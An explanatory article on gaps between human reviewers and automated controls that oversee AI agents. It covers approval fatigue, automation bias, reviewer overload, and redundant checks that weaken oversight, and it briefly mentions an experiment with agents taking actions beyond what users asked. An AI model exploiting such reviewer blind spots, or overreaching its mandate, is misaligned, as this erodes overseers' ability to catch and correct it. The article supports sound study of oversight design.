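# Responsibility gaps between human staff and automated controls on AI systems

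## What is a responsibility gap between staff and automated controls?

Organisations that run AI systems divide the work of supervising them between software and people. Software filters, scores, logs and blocks, while people set limits, approve exceptions, answer alerts and shut things down. Organisations usually split the work this way because people cannot read every message a busy system sends, and filters cannot judge whether an unusual case deserves an exception. A responsibility gap can mean either a supervisory task that no person or software actually performs (the practical sense) or a harm for which no one can fairly be blamed (the moral sense).

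Philosophers have written mostly about the moral sense, while organisations tend to encounter the practical one. They often notice it late, because a duty that nobody performs causes no trouble until someone needs it done.

### One refund, four parties

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to answer customers and issue refunds. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools and accounts as well as producing text. An outside vendor supplies the agent's language model. An automated filter checks each refund against a list of rules. A customer service reviewer approves any refund above $500, and an on-call engineer receives alerts when something looks wrong.

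Suppose a customer writes that a $900 coffee machine arrived broken, and attaches a photograph. The agent looks up the order and proposes a full refund. The filter confirms that the order exists, is less than thirty days old and has not already been refunded, then holds the payment because it exceeds $500. The reviewer opens the case, reads the agent's four-line summary and clicks "approve", which releases the payment. The payment triggers no alert, so the engineer never hears of it, and the vendor knows only that the retailer used its service.

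Every party did its job, but nobody looked at the photograph, which the customer had found online. The filter does not process images, and the reviewer's summary recorded only that the customer had supplied a photograph.

### The duties, and who performs them

Supervising the agent involves seven control duties. Someone or something must set limits on what the agent may do unaided, detect signs of a problem, interpret them, decide on a response, stop a payment or the whole agent, notify the people who need to know, and restore things afterwards by recovering money and correcting accounts. The table lists these duties against the four parties.

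| Control duty | Filter | Reviewer | On-call engineer | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set limits | Applies rules that date from launch | | | Trains the model to refuse certain requests |
| Detect | Checks each refund against the rules | Looks for oddities in refunds above $500 | Receives alerts on volume and errors | Watches for faults in the model |
| Interpret | | Reads the agent's summary | Searches the logs for a cause | |
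| Decide | Passes or holds each refund | Approves or rejects refunds above $500 | | |
| Stop | Holds a single payment | Rejects a single payment | | Can withdraw the model altogether |
| Notify | Sends alerts to the engineer | | Emails the head of customer service | Announces new model versions |
| Restore | | | | |

A row has a gap when no person or system in it actually does the work. An empty cell alone is not a gap, because the four parties don't all need to do everything.

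The work can also be divided in other ways. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for human oversight as a loop of four steps: overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide, and intervene. Monitoring corresponds roughly to detecting, and assessing to interpreting. Limits appear in the loop as the goals against which overseers judge a risk. Intervening includes correcting a single output, halting a process, escalating a decision (passing it to someone with the authority to act) and redesigning the system. It helps to split that step for the refund agent, because a single "intervene" step would hide the fact that the retailer has three ways to stop something but no way to put it right afterwards. Engineers who analyse the hazards of control structures draw similar maps.

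Gaube and colleagues' definition also requires oversight to be deliberate. An organisation has to designate people for it, train them and give them a place in its structure. Under that definition, the empty bottom row of the table is a failure of oversight even if no one has lost money because of it yet.

### Five kinds of gap

The bottom row shows the simplest kind of gap, *a duty given to nobody*. For example, a software fault might cause a system to pay two hundred customers twice over a weekend. The engineer finds and repairs the fault on Monday, the alert clears, and the engineering team considers the incident over. But recovering the second payments was never anyone's job, so the customers keep the money unless an accountant notices.

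A row can also look full and still contain a gap, because *each party believes that the other performs the duty*. This happened with the photograph. The reviewer assumed that if a case had passed the filter, its evidence had already been checked. The programmers who wrote the filter had left photographs out because they expected a person to look at any large claim. Both beliefs were reasonable, and the table encouraged them by showing two entries side by side under "Detect". Gaube and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried out their template for documenting oversight on four settings: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles and decision thresholds revealed a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two people whom the plan formally designated as overseers. Because this finding concerns a plan,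 it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in working organisations, but it does suggest that such a gap can be visible on paper before it does any harm.

Another kind of gap is *authority without capacity*, in which someone has the recognised right to make a decision but lacks the time, information or skill to understand it first. The reviewer has full authority over refunds above $500. If 300 of them arrive in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each, without breaks, and her main source is a summary written by the system whose proposal she is judging. Her row in the table is accurate, but an auditor can learn almost nothing from it. Gaube and colleagues say the ability to intervene requires skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and coordination with other overseers, as well as access and permissions. They set separate conditions for the monitoring that precedes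 intervention: the right information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. A click on "approve" is evidence only that the reviewer had permission. Some writers use the term "responsibility vacuum" for cases where decisions are approved too fast for the approver to understand them at all.

The on-call engineer has the opposite problem, *knowledge without authority*. At two in the morning, an alert shows refunds running at six times the normal rate. Within ten minutes he has traced the rise to a corrupted returns database and knows that nearly every payment is wrong. Only the head of customer service may stop the agent, and she is asleep, so he emails her. The filter keeps passing refunds that satisfy its rules, and the retailer loses money on a problem it has already detected and understood.

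Finally, a duty can *lapse when the system, the staff or the vendor changes*. At launch the agent offered only refunds, and the filter's rules counted refunds. Each month an analyst compared the rules with the agent's behaviour, but in spring she moved to another department and no one took over the comparison. In summer the vendor released a new version of the model, which offered unhappy customers store credit more readily than the old one, and the filter has no rule about store credit. If someone had filled in the table on launch day, the top row would have been in order then but would now be out of date.

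These gaps arise at different times, which is one reason a single inspection will miss some. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) sorts the failures of joint work between people and AI into four stages: task allocation, interaction, feedback, and long-term adoption. The allocation stage includes "authority confusion", where ambiguous design makes it unclear who can decide what. The paper also warns against reducing people to button-clicking monitors for short-term efficiency. The unowned duty and the doubly assumed one belong to the allocation stage. The reviewer's 96 seconds are an interaction problem, where reading and checking AI output becomes a burden in itself. Feedback can fail when operators get so many warnings that they ignore the ones that matter. During long-term adoption, people lose skills they no longer practise, and it becomes less clear who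 answers for errors.

Ahmed and colleagues also propose that these failures reinforce one another. In their account, overload leads people to accept the machine's output, habitual acceptance erodes their skill, and unclear responsibility encourages them to stop trying. The sequence is plausible, but Ahmed and colleagues drew it from a synthesis of other researchers' studies and say that the causal pathways remain largely untested. Their scheme is more useful for deciding when to check for these failures than for estimating how often they occur.

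### Approval before, monitoring during, review afterwards

Which duties fall to software depends a good deal on when the person enters.

When an action needs prior approval, the agent proposes a refund and a person approves or rejects it before the money leaves the account. This may be the strongest arrangement for the cases that reach the reviewer, but software decides which cases those are. The filter alone decides refunds below $500, so setting that threshold means leaving most refunds to software. Software also selects what the reviewer sees and makes the payment after she approves it. If the amount changed between approval and payment, her approval would not stop the changed amount from being paid.

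With monitoring during operation, the agent acts unless someone steps in. Software makes nearly all the decisions and detects most of the problems, since the engineer learns of them through alerts whose thresholds someone set in advance. The engineer interprets the alerts and can stop the agent if given the power to do so. Gaube and colleagues point out, citing research on vigilance, that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive watching. They add that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems of many interacting models, which might instead need built-in restrictions before deployment.

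When staff review actions only afterwards, software handles each action, including any decision to stop it. But the reviewer can see patterns across cases, such as one household making a dozen separate claims of $80. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues for audits over long periods because an agent's reach can widen by small steps that each look reasonable on their own. If the log keeps only the agent's final answers, the auditor cannot tell what information the agent had, what it tried or who authorised the result. Review also comes too late to prevent the actions it examines. It can only lead to repairs and better rules, provided that somebody has the duty to make them.

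DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, writes about agents that run scientific computing jobs and would combine all of these. One process drafts a change, a separate critic examines it along with the evidence, a gate holds sensitive actions for further approval, and the component that executes the change works in a restricted environment. Monitoring continues while it runs, and an auditor reads the trace later. He would scale the effort to what the agent can change and how hard the change is to undo. Refunding a regular customer, whom the retailer can still reach, needs less checking than permanently deleting her account. He offers a design sketch, with no trial to show how much harm it prevents, and concedes that several checkers with the same blind spot can all miss the same problem.

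### When nobody can fairly take the blame

So far, a gap has meant work that goes undone, but there is also a moral question of who is to blame after harm occurs. This question arises if, for example, the agent mistakes an honest customer for a fraudster and closes her account the day before a family wedding, leaving her order unshipped.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for some machines no one is responsible for the outcome. A person can fairly be held responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which requires that she knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives. The operating manual of an ordinary machine passes this control from maker to user by stating what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If a user burns her house down with a candle, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is, because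 candles do not explode in normal use.

A machine that goes on learning after its sale has no such manual. Matthias imagines an adaptive elevator in an office tower that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible overall, but neither it nor the building's owner could have predicted this wait, because the elevator had changed its own settings in response to the building's traffic. Errors are part of how such a machine learns, so nobody can remove them all in advance. Matthias concludes that, since society will not give these machines up, it faces a growing class of harms for which blaming anyone would be unjust.

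Matthias considers whether a human supervisor could close the gap by checking each decision, using the example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He rejects the idea because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available to verify each result. He adds that supervision is impossible where the machine has more information than the operator, or works too fast and with too many variables for a person to follow. The refund reviewer, with her 96 seconds, faces a milder form of the same problem.

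The refund agent only partly fits Matthias's argument because, unlike the elevator, it does not retrain itself after each customer. But Matthias saw the loss of control as gradual, and he thought the makers of even a finished neural network had lost some control, because they can find out what it will do only by testing it.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described one of four responsibility gaps, and that machine learning is not its only cause. Long before machine learning, large bureaucracies and companies produced harms without a culprit, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the gap Matthias described a *culpability gap*, in which something bad and avoidable happens, such as a crash involving an automated car, and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.

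People owe one another reasons for what they do, and a *gap in moral accountability* arises when they cannot give them. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to explain a diagnosis to her patient, and the retailer's reviewer may be equally unable to tell a customer why she lost her account. When a public body owes the explanation, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a *gap in public accountability*. It widens as discretion moves from case workers, whom citizens could meet, to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors. A refund agent would raise this problem if a city's benefits office ran it, but not if a shop did.

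Their last gap concerns *active responsibility*, the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote good outcomes. The gap arises when the people who design, run or use a system do not see that duty as theirs, or lack the skill or will to carry it out. Their example is a manager who sincerely believes that her product benefits the public and that its side effects are not her concern. This gap is closest to the practical one, because people who do not regard prevention as their job leave rows of a table empty.

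### The reply: designers and managers still answer

Matthias allows in a footnote that the elevator's maker might still be responsible for selling such elevators if it had not properly advertised the dangers. His critics have built on this point. Someone who cannot predict what a machine will do may still know that it is unpredictable, and switching it on is then her decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hold that a car company's manager can legitimately be blamed for putting on public roads a vehicle whose behaviour she knew nobody could sufficiently predict. They are less sure about blaming the developers, who have less power over such decisions.

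In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that either a harm is blameless, so no blame is missing, or the blame belongs indirectly to designers, engineers, developers, manufacturers or regulators. They say people should worry instead about machines that carry more risk than is morally acceptable. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) describe a "control gap" as a mismatch between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have. DeBardeleben reaches a similar conclusion from engineering, arguing that the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use) owns the deployment and that the model is a component inside it.

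The reply seems right for the customer with the closed account. A manager chose to let the agent close accounts without human review, and she could have chosen otherwise. The reply is less convincing when forty people at three organisations each made a small, defensible choice. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci observe that legal regimes built on individual fault work poorly when many minor faults add up.

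Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also discuss a calmer response, which they attribute to Simpson and Müller. Society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and it could accept the same of AI, provided that the risk is as low as technology allows and no individual bears too much of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some blameless harm is tolerable, but they object that what counts as reasonable care for AI is itself in dispute, and that a purely technical threshold would leave engineers to decide it. The disagreement is partly about terminology, and *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the single concept with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

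### Why closing one gap can leave the other open

Naming a responsible person is the quickest way to deal with the moral gap, but if that person can't prevent the harm, naming them hides the gap without closing it, because the blame is unfair. The retailer could write into its policy that the reviewer is responsible for every refund above $500. Everyone would then know whom to blame the next time a false claim got through, but she would still have 96 seconds. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, and of blame that shifts from designers and organisations onto individual overseers, who become scapegoats.

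Compensation schemes, and legal liability more generally, have a similar limit. They can settle who pays for a wrongly closed account without stopping the agent from closing others. DeBardeleben separates the question of "who pays after failure" from what keeps a doubtful action from going through. The prospect of paying does give a company a reason to fill the empty rows, but the incentive is uneven. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that liability does not reach risky conduct that has not yet caused provable harm, and that a rich company may be able to afford the bill.

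An organisation can also perform all seven duties well and still meet an error that no one could have foreseen. Matthias gives a simple example of blameless loss that involves no learning machine. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a radio delay of twenty minutes, and it falls into a hole. No one is to blame, and society bears the loss. Or every duty may have a named owner with the power to change or stop the system, but none of these owners can explain to the customer why the model classified her as a fraudster. A practical gap can also exist when it is clear who is to blame. If a manager had heard twice that nobody was recovering double payments and did nothing, the duty went undone and the manager was at fault.

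A condition called tracing, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take from earlier work on "meaningful human control", applies to both problems. For each relevant action of a system, at least one person involved in its design, development or use should understand well enough what the system can and cannot do. That person should also recognise, and be able to fulfil, her role as someone who may have to answer for what it does. The retailer would probably fail this test. The vendor's engineers know the model but not the refund rules, the reviewer accepts her role but has never learned what the filter doesn't check, and the analyst who came closest to meeting both requirements now works in another department.

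## When does human review stop working as a check?

The retailer's reviewer may reject any refund above $500, and she has 96 seconds to decide. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes the extreme form of her situation, in which a decision takes effect and nobody has both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. To meet the paper's demanding standard for capacity, a person must be able to work out, in the time available, what went into the decision, what it will do and how it might go wrong.

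Human review works as a check only if the same person has both the authority to stop a decision and the capacity to understand it. If an on-call engineer understands why a refund is bad but the reviewer approves it without understanding it, there is a responsibility gap, even though the company as a whole had the knowledge and power to stop the refund.

### How many decisions can one person check?

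Romanchuk and Bondar write about software teams in which AI agents propose changes to a program, automated tests run on each change, and a person approves it before it goes live. They compare G, the number of decisions that need approval in a given period, with H, the number that a person can properly verify in that period. While G is no larger than H, the reviewer can look into every decision. Once G exceeds τH, she has less time for each decision than she needs to understand it. The threshold τ (tau) depends on the difficulty of the decisions, her expertise and her tools.

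Suppose the retailer's programmers also use AI agents, which make 300 changes to its software a day, and one engineer has six hours a day to review them. She has 72 seconds for each. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, her H is 24 changes a day, and the retailer would need 12.5 reviewers to keep up. She could instead review 24 changes properly and approve the other 276 without review, and the approval log would look the same as if she had spent 72 seconds on each. But if she picks the 24 at random, a dangerous change has only an 8% chance of getting a proper review.

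Romanchuk and Bondar claim that review fails abruptly at the threshold, in what they call a phase transition. Beyond it, they say, the reviewer still signs but her understanding no longer affects the outcome. They argue from assumptions and present no measurements. They give no value for τ and say the argument needs none, because for any fixed H some G is large enough to exceed the threshold. That is true, but an organisation cannot use it to determine whether it has crossed the threshold. The shift may also be less abrupt than they claim, because a reviewer with seventy-two seconds may have too little time to understand a change but enough to notice that it deletes the customer database.

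The argument also assumes that every decision needs an individual's sign-off, that nobody is responsible for whole batches, and that managers value speed over depth. It applies only to decisions that are irreversible or costly to get wrong, such as payments and software releases. Romanchuk and Bondar offer three remedies, each of which lowers G or drops one of these assumptions. An organisation can produce fewer decisions, make someone responsible for a batch or a whole system, or let software decide openly and accept liability for the results itself, in which case no individual answers for any single decision.

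### Can more automated checks mean less inspection?

Managers often add automated checks when a reviewer is overloaded, but Romanchuk and Bondar think this can make matters worse. They call the effect "CI amplification", after continuous integration, the practice of automatically building and testing every change to a program. Reading a green tick takes less effort than reading the change. If the reviewer gets ten more ticks and no more time, she will spend more of her 72 seconds on ticks. After some months she may hardly open the code at all, and she then becomes slower at understanding it when she has to. H falls, even though the company employs as many reviewers as before.

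One objection is that good automated checks also stop bad changes before they reach the reviewer. A program can become safer while its reviewer understands less of it, and Romanchuk and Bondar agree that automated tests correctly test what they cover. Their claim is about whether anyone can answer for the decision, and it doesn't show that more checks cause more accidents.

An experiment on code review supports the part of the claim about attention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews on six projects in which the researchers had planted faults. Some developers started from a review written by ChatGPT and accepted most of the issues it raised. According to the summary in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), they concentrated on the places it pointed to and overlooked problems elsewhere. *(When)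 Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) adds that the AI reviews led people to find more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The experiment was small and used a model that is now old. A better model would miss less, so the narrowed attention would do less harm, but the reviewers would still be a poor safeguard against what it missed.

### A thousand false alarms for nine real ones

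The calculation is different for people who monitor a running system, because most of what they see is harmless. Suppose the retailer's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. An automated control flags 90% of the harmful actions and, by mistake, 1% of the harmless ones. That produces 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so less than 1% of alerts reveal a real problem. If each alert takes five minutes to investigate, investigating them all takes 84 hours of work a day, or 14 people working six hours each.

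Improving detection barely helps, because even if a control caught all ten harmful actions, reviewers would still have to find them among 1,000 false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help far more, since about one alert in twelve would then be real, but a control that flags fewer actions usually misses more harmful ones.

Security teams already have queues like this. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that companies face more than 3,000 security alerts a day, that two-thirds of the teams handling them cannot keep up, and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. If the retailer's staff opened a random half of their queue, they would find four or five of the ten harmful actions. The retailer's overall detection rate would then be about 45%, even though the vendor's brochure would still list the control's rate as 90%.

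### Why people miss what they are watching for

Hiring 14 people would solve the staffing shortfall, but they might still miss problems. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. A supervisor might make operators write down the readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

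Time pressure makes this worse. Operators who ran industrial plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer woken by his phone at two in the morning doesn't have that time, so if he has to act quickly, he does so with very little information.

Skills fade without use, and so does the ability to recall how a system behaves, so a person who has only watched the automation for a year may be a beginner again when it fails. Handling the failure is likely to take more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, which later generations would not have. She also thought that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

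Two decades before Matthias, Bainbridge also objected that people cannot check a machine in real time if it decides faster and better than they do. She thought they could judge, at most, whether the results look acceptable.

Later research separated two ways people rely too much on automation. Complacency is a failure to monitor an automated system closely enough, and automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated aid says or to miss what it fails to flag. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that attention plays a central part in each. Both affect experts as well as novices. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for people's attention, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent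 it.

Romanchuk and Bondar distinguish their argument from this research. They say that beyond their threshold, a reviewer relies on automated signals because she has no alternative, however careful she is. Both explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies. Adding eleven or twelve reviewers would give everyone 15 minutes per change, but those reviewers could still defer to the green ticks.

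### What security analysts missed when an AI had cleared it

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a trial at Microsoft that measured this kind of deference in professionals. Bono randomly assigned 167 security analysts to three groups, and each analyst sorted 25 emails that staff had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 worked without AI, 56 saw the verdicts and reasons of Microsoft's agent, and 59 received their emails in the order the agent had chosen but did not know that an AI was involved. The agent had made no errors on the original emails, so Bono inserted some, including a verdict of "not malicious" on one malicious email in each queue.

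Analysts who saw that false all-clear missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, analysts misjudged it 54% of the time, compared with 48% in the control group, a difference well within chance. Analysts seem to have investigated when the agent gave a warning and checked less carefully when it gave an all-clear.

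The analysts had reason to trust the agent, because Bono had told them, accurately for this experiment, that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Each queue contained 20 emails with that verdict. Analysts who saw it classified about 17 of them correctly, compared with about 13 in the control group, but they were also nearly three times as likely to let the attack through. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy would see an improvement and miss that the analysts had become a weaker check on the agent.

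Bono concludes that analysts should not spend time on emails the agent has cleared, and Microsoft's product already closes those cases without human review. On the original emails, where the agent was always right, skipping the cleared ones let analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. With an agent that caught only 80% of attacks, analyst and agent together caught 70%, while unaided analysts caught 79%. The trial could not distinguish this difference from chance. Bono works for the company that sells the agent and constructed the agent's errors himself, although his main finding, about false all-clears, does not favor the product.

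The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) also reports results that favour using AI. In simulated investigations, analysts using a platform from Dropzone AI finished 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate. This is good evidence that AI, or at least this product, can help analysts with ordinary cases. But average accuracy does not show whether analysts would catch the platform's mistakes.

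### What approval rates can and cannot tell

Coding agents ask for permission very often. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 93% of prompts, according to an early Anthropic figure reported by the newsletter Resilient Cyber. By August 2026 they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

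A high approval rate is weak evidence, by itself, that human review has stopped working. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, so they do object to some things. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a routine command does.

Anthropic tested whether people were reading permission prompts by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, once in each session, replacing the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can explain only part of the problem, because most testers approved the command even early in a session. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused six of the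 116 commands that the classifier let through.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission prompts with the classifier. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have cared less than they would in their own work. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that I expect better incentives would narrow it but not reverse it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

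Asking people to approve fewer actions can let more unwanted ones through. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third wrote rules in advance for matters such as spending money and deleting things. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the people who wrote them blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than those who judged every action.

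This was because they mostly declined to decide in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they tended to say yes. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 when asked. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause. The results suggest that approving each action can work reasonably well for 18 decisions, but a programmer may face far more in a working day. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners' level of oversight varied with risk, trust and time pressure, and warned that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

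The same drift appears in real code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code written by AI agents approved more and wrote less as they gained experience. Comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79, and words per review from 18.6 to 13.5. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points made about 0.5 fewer comments per review, while those with stable approval rates did not comment less. The paper interprets this as declining effort, but better code from the agents could produce much the same pattern, since good code needs fewer comments and deserves more approvals.

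### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring G and H. It covers 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the main program. The company reached the target about ten months later. By then, total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

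| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times) |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

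The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three reviews a month, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this if H were roughly fixed. Automated review also spread as human review thinned, which fits Romanchuk and Bondar's amplification claim, but the tripled volume could have caused this without any amplification. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the shift was deliberate.

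People still commented on about a fifth of changes, however, so human review did not suddenly collapse. After the target was set, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. A silent approval may also follow a careful reading, which the logs do not record.

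The strongest evidence that little went wrong is what happened to the code afterwards. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the unmerged share grew by two-thirds. That would be odd if reviewers had simply approved everything, although authors also abandon their own changes. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Authors also did not open a disproportionate number of bug fixes in the two weeks after merging AI-written code.

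If thinner review had let in much more code that visibly broke things, developers would probably have reverted more of it. Flat revert rates are therefore good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. But a revert happens only when someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. Revert rates therefore leave out security holes that nobody has found and code that works today but will be hard to maintain in two years.

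Rare but serious flaws would hardly show up in the revert rate either. If one pull request in 10,000 contained such a flaw, the 196,212 in the study would include about 20. If weaker review doubled that number and developers reverted them all, the revert rate would rise by about 0.01 percentage points.

The flat rates also don't show how much human review had been contributing. The AI reviewers may have caught whatever people stopped catching, or people may never have caught many serious faults. The company was an unusually favourable case, with many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, and the largest gains in output came in the newer code.

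Evidence from open-source projects on how often people skip review altogether is less worrying. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost nothing without review, whether a person or an agent had written it. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), changes from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human changes, though all five agents' changes merged faster. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that human review was typically about eight percentage points less common for AI-assisted changes, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell over the same period.

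Projects that skip review seem to do so selectively. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that, in these projects, 25% of agents' bug fixes were merged without review, compared with 69% of their changes to tests. This may be a sensible way to use limited attention, since a faulty test does not break the product directly. But a reviewer who trusts a change because it passed its tests may be relying on tests that nobody has read.

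## When does adding a second checker make oversight weaker?

An organisation that doubts its reviewer often adds a second check. Whether this helps depends on how the reviewer works once the second check exists, and a calculation shows how far she can relax before adding it makes oversight weaker.

Suppose the retailer's reviewer, working alone, misses a share h = 5% of false refund claims. The retailer then buys an automated fraud check that misses a share a = 10% of them. The check rejects every claim it flags, and the reviewer examines every claim it passes.

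Out of 1,000 false claims, the check rejects 900 and passes 100. If the reviewer still catches 95% of what reaches her, the retailer pays five of the original 1,000, or 0.5%. In general, if the check misses a fraction a of false claims, the reviewer misses a fraction h, and the two fail independently, the pair misses a × h.

But the reviewer now knows that every claim on her screen has passed a fraud check. Let h′ be the share she misses of the false claims that the check has passed. The pair then misses a × h′ of all false claims. If she relaxes so much that h′ is 60%, the retailer pays 60 false claims, or 6%, compared with 50 before it bought the check.

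The pair does worse than the reviewer alone when a × h′ is greater than h, or equivalently when h′ is greater than h/a. Here that threshold is 5% divided by 10%, or 50%. The pair can't miss more than the check would alone, so however much the reviewer relaxes, the pair can do worse than she did alone only if the check misses more than she did.

An average can hide this. The retailer's filter ignores photographs, so a is 100% for claims that rest on a picture found online. The threshold h/a then equals h, and any relaxation makes the retailer worse at catching those claims, however well the filter handles the rest.

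### When the reviewer sees only flagged cases

Many organisations send the reviewer only the cases that software flags. She can then approve honest claims that were flagged by mistake, but she can't catch the false claims the software misses because she never sees them. With the same figures, the check passes 100 false claims for payment. If the reviewer wrongly clears 5% of the 900 false claims it flags, another 45 get through. The retailer then pays 145 false claims, or 14.5%, which is more than with either the check or the reviewer alone.

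The arrangement may still be worthwhile if rejecting honest customers is expensive. But the reviewer reduces false alarms and increases misses, so the retailer shouldn't count her as extra protection against fraud. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts working with the weaker agent also missed more attacks than the agent did, so they must have dismissed some that it had correctly flagged.

### Shared faults, less effort and new faults

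Two checks often miss the same cases. In a common-cause failure, one fault defeats several safeguards at once. If the fraud check and the reviewer both use the same returns database, a wrong entry there will mislead both. Some cases are also hard for both checks. A skilful forgery is more likely than a clumsy one to pass the fraud check, so the false claims that reach the reviewer are harder to spot than average, and h′ exceeds h even if she works as carefully as before.

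Adding a second check makes oversight weaker only if the reviewer changes how she works or the check introduces a problem of its own. Shared faults can cancel the benefit of the second check, but they can't by themselves make the pair worse than the reviewer alone. If she works exactly as before, she would have missed any claim that both miss anyway.

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could increase the danger. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three reasons as "common-mode error", "social shirking" and "overcompensation".

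Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe* gives two of Sagan's examples of additions that introduce new faults. Adding two engines to a twin-engine aircraft makes a total loss of power less likely, but it doubles the number of engines that could explode and bring the aircraft down. Extra bodyguards increase the chance that one of them is an infiltrator. Software can have the same problem. If the retailer runs two filters, it needs a rule for when they disagree, and an error in that rule could release payments that both filters would have held. Each addition also makes the system harder for the on-call engineer to understand.

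Overcompensation means taking larger risks because one feels better protected. The retailer would overcompensate if it raised the limit for unreviewed refunds from $500 to $2,000 because it had bought a fraud check.

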